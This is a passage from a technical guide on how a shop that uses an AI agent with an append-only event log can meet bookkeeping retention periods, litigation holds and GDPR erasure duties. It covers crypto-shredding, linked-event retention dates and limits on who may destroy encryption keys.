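Suppose the shop opens a German subsidiary with its own books. On 29 December 2026 the agent again refunds 540 euros instead of 54. The subsidiary makes the last entry in its 2026 books in March 2027. An employee discovers the mistake on 10 May, adds a correction and emails the customer to ask for the extra 486 euros back.

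The retention periods depend partly on how the shop uses its log. Here the log is the authoritative record from which software computes the accounts, so its refund events are probably part of the books, which the shop must keep for ten years. If the shop used the log only to support entries in a separate accounting system, the events would more likely be vouchers, which it must keep for eight years. An accountant should decide which classification applies.

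| Record | Category | Period | Keep until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of 29 December 2026 | Books for 2026, last entry in March 2027 | Ten years | End of 2037 |
| Correction of 10 May 2027 | Books for 2027, last entry in March 2028 | Ten years | End of 2038 |
| Card company's receipt for the refund, December 2026 | Voucher | Eight years | End of 2034 |
| Email to the customer, 10 May 2027 | Business letter | Six years | End of 2033 |
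| Agent's session log, 29 December 2026 | None, if the required records are also stored elsewhere | Six months, by the shop's own choice | 29 June 2027 |

When several minimum periods apply to the same record, the record must be kept until the last one ends. If the AI Act also covered the refund event, its six-month minimum would not change how long that record must be kept.

If the shop deleted each event on its own date, the refund would disappear a year before its correction. A reader in 2038 would find an entry that corrects an event nobody can look up. The shop should therefore keep linked events together. For an event *e*, the date is

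*K*(*e*) = max { *D*(*r*, *x*) : *x* ∈ *L*(*e*), *r* ∈ *R*(*x*) }

*L*(*e*) contains *e* and every event that corrects it or that it corrects, directly or through other corrections. *R*(*x*) contains the rules that cover event *x*, and *D*(*r*, *x*) is the date when rule *r* allows the shop to delete *x*. For the refund, the two dates are the end of 2037 and the end of 2038, so the shop keeps both events until the end of 2038.

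The law sets minimum retention periods, but privacy law also limits how long the shop may keep personal data. The shop would have to justify the extra year for the refund, and it should not keep the customer's whole conversation until 2038 just because it led to a refund. It can avoid this by storing conversations separately and recording the reason for each refund in the refund event.

Deleting old events also removes the starting point for a replay. Before the shop deletes the events of 2026, it should append an opening event that records the year-end balances, much as bookkeepers carry balances forward.

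### Litigation holds

A lawsuit can override all these dates. In the US, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually issue a litigation hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything that might matter to the case, whether by hand or automatically.

Suppose the agent tells a US customer on 10 January that a cracked bicycle fork is safe to ride, and the customer crashes. On 2 June a lawyer's letter arrives. The main log records only a closed inquiry for that conversation, so the session log, which is due to be deleted on 10 July, may hold the only copy of the agent's advice. The shop has to suspend that deletion, and it should also preserve the agent's instructions, its model version and any product data it read. Some of these are stored outside the log, in systems that delete old versions after a few days.

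Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the evidence can't be replaced. The court may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it. An agent that deletes old files during a lawsuit probably has no such intent in the legal sense, but its owner would still have to explain why it had permission to delete them.

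Legal holds can be broad. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs under that order ended in September 2025.

Regulators can impose similar duties. The amended AI Act, as published on EUR-Lex, lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to keep all data and documents the office considers necessary for checking compliance. This power mainly concerns very large online platforms and providers that build both a general-purpose model and the system based on it. The shop would rarely receive such an order, but the company that supplies its agent might.

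The shop can record a hold as an event, with the customers, orders and dates it covers, the reason, and the person who imposed it. The process that deletes expired records then deletes a record *e* only if *K*(*e*) has passed and no active hold covers *e* or anything linked to it. The same check must apply to session logs, file versions and backups. The agent may read the list of holds but should have no tool for lifting one. When the case ends, the shop's lawyer adds a release event, and any records whose dates have passed become due for deletion.

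## Erasing personal data from a log that is never rewritten

A litigation hold stops the shop from deleting records, but a customer can demand that it delete them. Suppose Ana Ruiz, customer 2204, is the German subsidiary's customer who got 540 euros back instead of 54. On 3 June 2027 she asks the shop to erase everything it has about her. The log contains her name, her old and new addresses, and notes from her conversations with the agent, but the shop designed the log so that nobody could remove an entry.

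The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the subsidiary, and it makes no exception for append-only storage.

### What the GDPR requires

Under the principle of storage limitation, the shop may keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. This applies even if no customer ever complains.

Article 16, the right to rectification, requires the shop to correct inaccurate data about people without undue delay. People can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by a "supplementary statement" (UK version of the law, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Right to rectification*).

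Article 17 gives them a right to erasure if at least one of six grounds applies:

- The shop no longer needs the data for the original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the shop has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
- The shop used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

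The shop can refuse if it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. The other exceptions cover free expression, public health, and archiving, research or statistics.

Ana's request succeeds only in part. German law requires the shop to keep the refund and its correction, and if she still owes the 486 euros, the shop may keep the data it needs to claim the money. It has no such reason to keep her phone number or the agent's notes on her delivery preferences. The shop has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. It must explain any refusal and tell her that she can complain to a regulator.

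### Why a correction is not an erasure

If the agent recorded Ana's address as 41 Elm Road instead of 14, the shop can add a correction record. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, accepts in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a later entry cancelling an earlier one can sometimes satisfy the right to rectification, even though the first entry remains visible.

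In other cases, rectifying an error requires erasing data. If the agent files a stranger's diagnosis in Ana's record, a cancelling entry would leave the diagnosis visible to anyone who reads the log.

Neither adding an entry to the log nor archiving Ana's record can satisfy a request for erasure, because the data stay in storage. Regulators have seen organizations that let people delete an account or an app but kept the data in their internal systems, believing they had complied.

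### What regulators found in 2025

That finding comes from the EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action*, published in February 2026. Thirty-two authorities examined how organizations handle erasure requests, and 764 organizations responded. Nearly two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average. The authorities identified seven recurring problems.

| Problem | Example of what the authorities found |
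|---|---|
| No written procedure | Some organizations could not locate all of a person's data, and one assumed that emails did not count |
| Too little training | Staff could fail to recognize an erasure request |
| Too little information for the public | Some organizations did not explain how to make a request or why they had refused one |
| Misused exceptions | Some applied an exception automatically, without examining the case |
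| Unclear retention periods | One organization applied its longest period to all its data |
| Backups | Many had no specific way to handle erasure requests there |
| Weak anonymization | Some only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes |

These results show which problems recur but not how common they are. Each authority chose which organizations to ask, and four of them got replies from only 0.6% to 14%. Most organizations that replied had received no erasure request in the previous two years, which may explain why many had no procedure.

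The EDPB recommends writing down the legal obligation behind each retention period. It also praises organizations that keep a "data deletion matrix", a table listing each type of data with its legal basis and retention period. The shop's table of dates for the refund, the receipt and the email is already close to such a matrix.

It accepts that changing backups is not always advisable, because an organization may need them intact after an attack. But the organization should then keep a list of erasure requests and reapply them to any system it restores. Half the authorities raised concerns about backups, and the EDPB may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups.

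Replacing "Ana Ruiz" with "customer 2204" is an example of weak anonymization. Anyone with the customer table can reverse it.

### The rules for blockchains

A blockchain is a log that many computers share. Each block of entries is linked to the one before by a hash, much as in the shop's chain, so altering an old entry would require the other computers to change their copies too. The EDPB published its final blockchain guidelines on 7 July 2026, with very few changes from the April 2025 draft, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

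Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that one organization runs for itself, but the EDPB suggests that their safeguards could help there too. The shop controls every copy of its log, so it can erase data more easily than a blockchain user can and would have even less excuse for failing to do so.

The EDPB rejects technical impossibility as a defence. It generally advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, and warns that an organization may have to delete the whole chain if it did not plan for deletion. During the consultation, some respondents wanted it to recognize particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB (2026) declined, so none of the cryptographic methods below has official approval.

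### Four ways to make erasure possible

The shop could store personal data outside the log, as the EDPB prefers for blockchains. Ana's two addresses would go into an ordinary table as records 881 and 882, and the log would record only that customer 2204's address changed from 881 to 882. To erase the addresses, the shop would delete both records. The hash chain would still pass its check because it never covered the addresses. The log would still contain the customer number, the time of the change and the record numbers. The addresses would also remain in backups of the table until those backups expire.

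The drawback is that the chain can't reveal tampering with the table. To fix this, the shop could log a code computed from each address. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because someone could hash every address in the city and look for a match. The EDPB therefore recommends adding a secret key or a long random value, which the shop stores outside the log and deletes along with the address. Another option is a cryptographic commitment, such as

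*C* = *g*ᵐ · *h*ʳ mod *p*

Here *m* is the address converted to a number, *r* is a secret random number, and *g*, *h* and *p* are public numbers. While the shop has *m* and *r*, it can show that the address is the one it originally logged by showing that they produce *C*. Once it deletes both, *C* reveals nothing about the address, even to someone with unlimited computing power, because every possible address would produce the same *C* with some value of *r*.

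Crypto-shredding keeps the data in the log but encrypts them with a separate key for each person. When Ana registers, the tool program creates a random key *K* and saves it in a key store, a separate system that holds only keys. Before it appends an event, it encrypts her personal data *m*:

*c* = *E*(*K*, *m*)

Only the encrypted text *c* goes into the log. The programs that build projections fetch *K* when they need to read *c*. To erase the data, the shop destroys *K*, which makes *c* unreadable in every copy of the log, including backups that nobody can alter. The hash chain stays intact because it covers *c*, which remains in the log along with the type and time of each event. An event about two people needs two keys. If the agent emails Ana's address to Ben Cole, the program encrypts the street with Ana's key and Ben's email address with Ben's key.

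The shop could also rewrite the log. A separate program copies every event into a new log, leaves out the data to be erased and recomputes the hashes. The shop then switches to the new log and destroys the old one, including its backups. This removes the data completely, but anyone who can do it could also remove evidence of fraud. Two people should therefore approve the list of changes, and the auditor should compare both logs before the shop destroys the old one. The auditor also needs the new final hash, because hashes saved after the first altered event no longer match. This is too much work to do for every request, but it suits rare accidents such as the stranger's diagnosis.

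Expiry by time segment takes the least effort. The shop starts a new session log each month and deletes the whole file once its last entry is six months old, so nobody has to search for names. But the shop can't delete a file early for one person, or while it contains anything the law requires the shop to keep. One authority in the 2025 action found it hard to conclude that organizations had acted without undue delay when they deleted data in stages over a long time.

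### Shredding Ana Ruiz's data

The shop's log uses crypto-shredding, with a separate key for each customer's records that share a deletion date. If all of Ana's records shared one key, destroying it would also make the refund record unreadable years before the law allows.

| Ana's key | What it encrypts | When the shop destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Addresses, phone number and the agent's notes | June 2027, after her request |
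| Letters of 2027 | The email asking for 486 euros | End of 2033 |
| Vouchers of 2026 | The card company's receipt | End of 2034 |
| Accounts | The refund and its correction, with her name | End of 2038 |

After the request, only the accounting software should be able to use the last three keys, because the agent no longer needs to read those records.

Destroying the contact key makes only the encrypted copies unreadable. By June 2027 the agent and other programs have been reading Ana's data for months, so readable copies exist in many places.

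| Where the data are | Effect of destroying the key | What else the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The log and its backups | The data become unreadable | Nothing for now |
| Backups of the key store | None, because they contain the key | Let them expire, and never put the key back |
| Projections and snapshots | None | Delete Ana's rows, or rebuild from the log |
| The agent's memory | None | Delete every note and summary about her |
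| Session logs | None | Delete her conversations, including prompts and tool results that copied her record |
| The company that supplies the model | None | Have it delete any stored prompts |
| The carrier and other recipients | None | Tell them about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

The agent's memory is probably the hardest to clean. A note such as "the customer on Elm Road complained twice" contains neither Ana's name nor her number, so a search for either will miss it. When the agent writes a note, the tool program should label it with the customer number of each customer it concerns. The shop's contract should also forbid the supplier to train models on the shop's conversations, because deleting a prompt doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) mention attacks that extract data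 from supposedly anonymous AI models.

The key store needs backups, because losing it would make every customer's records unreadable. But backups delay erasure. If the shop destroys Ana's key on 14 June and keeps backups for 14 days, the last copy disappears on 28 June, before the response is due on 3 July. With 30-day backups, that copy would survive until 14 July. The shop should also keep a list of destroyed keys outside the key store, so that anyone who restores an old backup can destroy those keys again.

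When a program replays the log and finds no key for an event, it should show "erased" and continue. To check the erasure, a colleague can rebuild the customer projection and search every system for Ana's name and street. The tool program then appends an event recording which key the shop destroyed, when and on whose authority, without repeating her name.

The accounts will show Ana's name beside the number 2204 until 2038. If the log's contact events also carry that number, anyone who can read the accounts can tell from the log when she moved and how often she wrote, even though the contents are unreadable. The shop should use a different random number for contact events and delete the record that connects it to 2204. The events would then reveal almost nothing about Ana, but the shop could still use them to check the rest of the chain.

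### Whether unreadable data are still personal data

The law does not clearly settle whether the encrypted text left in the log is still personal data. The EDPB states in its blockchain guidelines that "encrypted personal data is still personal data", which is plainly right while somebody has the key. Once the key is gone, the EDPB describes the data as unintelligible, but only if nobody copied the key beforehand, and only until someone breaks the encryption. It advises against storing even encrypted personal data on a blockchain.

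The EDPB's anonymization guidelines, a draft for public consultation, offer a better argument for crypto-shredding. Under the draft, data are anonymous for a particular holder if the means reasonably likely to be used leave only an insignificant chance of identifying someone. This test follows *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* explains that the regulators' 2014 opinion was stricter because it also considered whether "any other person" could identify someone. If nobody has Ana's key and the encryption is sound, the shop can argue that the text is anonymous for everyone.

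The shop would have to support that argument with evidence that every copy of the key is gone and that the remaining numbers and dates don't point to Ana. It can't rely on nobody wanting to decrypt her address, because the EDPB warns against treating a lack of motivation as protection. The EDPB's draft also says that encryption is meant to be reversible, so the shop has to consider whether someone could break it without the key. If a new technique later makes identification realistic, the data become personal again and the shop is responsible for them.

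New legislation may not resolve this soon. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, would add parts of the court's ruling to the definition of personal data. The EDPB opposed the change, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition in their negotiating position. Talks with the European Parliament were to follow.

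Whatever the legal answer, a thief who copies the encrypted log today can store it until someone finds a weakness in the encryption. The EDPB tells organizations to plan for this, including for quantum computers. The best-known quantum method for guessing a 256-bit key would cut the work from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸, which is still far out of reach. Many older public-key methods are much more vulnerable, so the shop should not use one to protect its customers' keys. The risk also depends on the kind of data, since a diagnosis could still harm Ana in 2060, when her 2027 address will be of little use to anyone.

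The safest course is to treat the encrypted text as personal data and delete it as soon as the shop can. If the shop divides the main log into yearly segments, it can delete the encrypted addresses when the last accounting record in the same segment expires. Crypto-shredding then has to protect Ana for about a decade instead of forever.

### Who may destroy a key

Destroying a key is irreversible. If the shop destroys the wrong customer's key, it will still have that customer's events but no way to read them. Destroying a key also destroys evidence, so someone who has cheated the shop might request erasure, or pose as Ana to request it, to cover up what they did.

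The order should therefore come from the person in charge of data protection, after staff have confirmed the customer's identity. A second person should check that no retention rule or litigation hold covers the records. The EDPB also recommends involving legal or compliance staff in any decision to refuse or postpone a request.

The agent can help by taking the request, logging it and listing the places where the customer's data might be. It should have no tool that destroys keys, and neither its account nor the tool program's should have permission to delete or replace one. Replacing a key is as dangerous as deleting it, because the new key can't decrypt the old events. A separate program with its own credentials should do the work, in two stages:

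| Date | What happens | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 June | Both people approve, and the program disables Ana's contact key | Yes, by enabling the key again |
| 7–14 June | No software can read the data, so a forgotten use shows up, such as an open order that needs an address | Yes |
| 14 June | The program checks for new litigation holds and destroys the key | Only from a backup, which the shop's rules forbid |
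| 28 June | The last backup containing the key expires | No |

The program should also limit how many keys it destroys in a day. Otherwise, a malicious email could lead the agent to file requests for hundreds of customers, and busy staff might approve them all. Some key stores encrypt every customer's key with one master key. Destroying the master key would erase every customer's data at once, so no single person or program should be able to do it.
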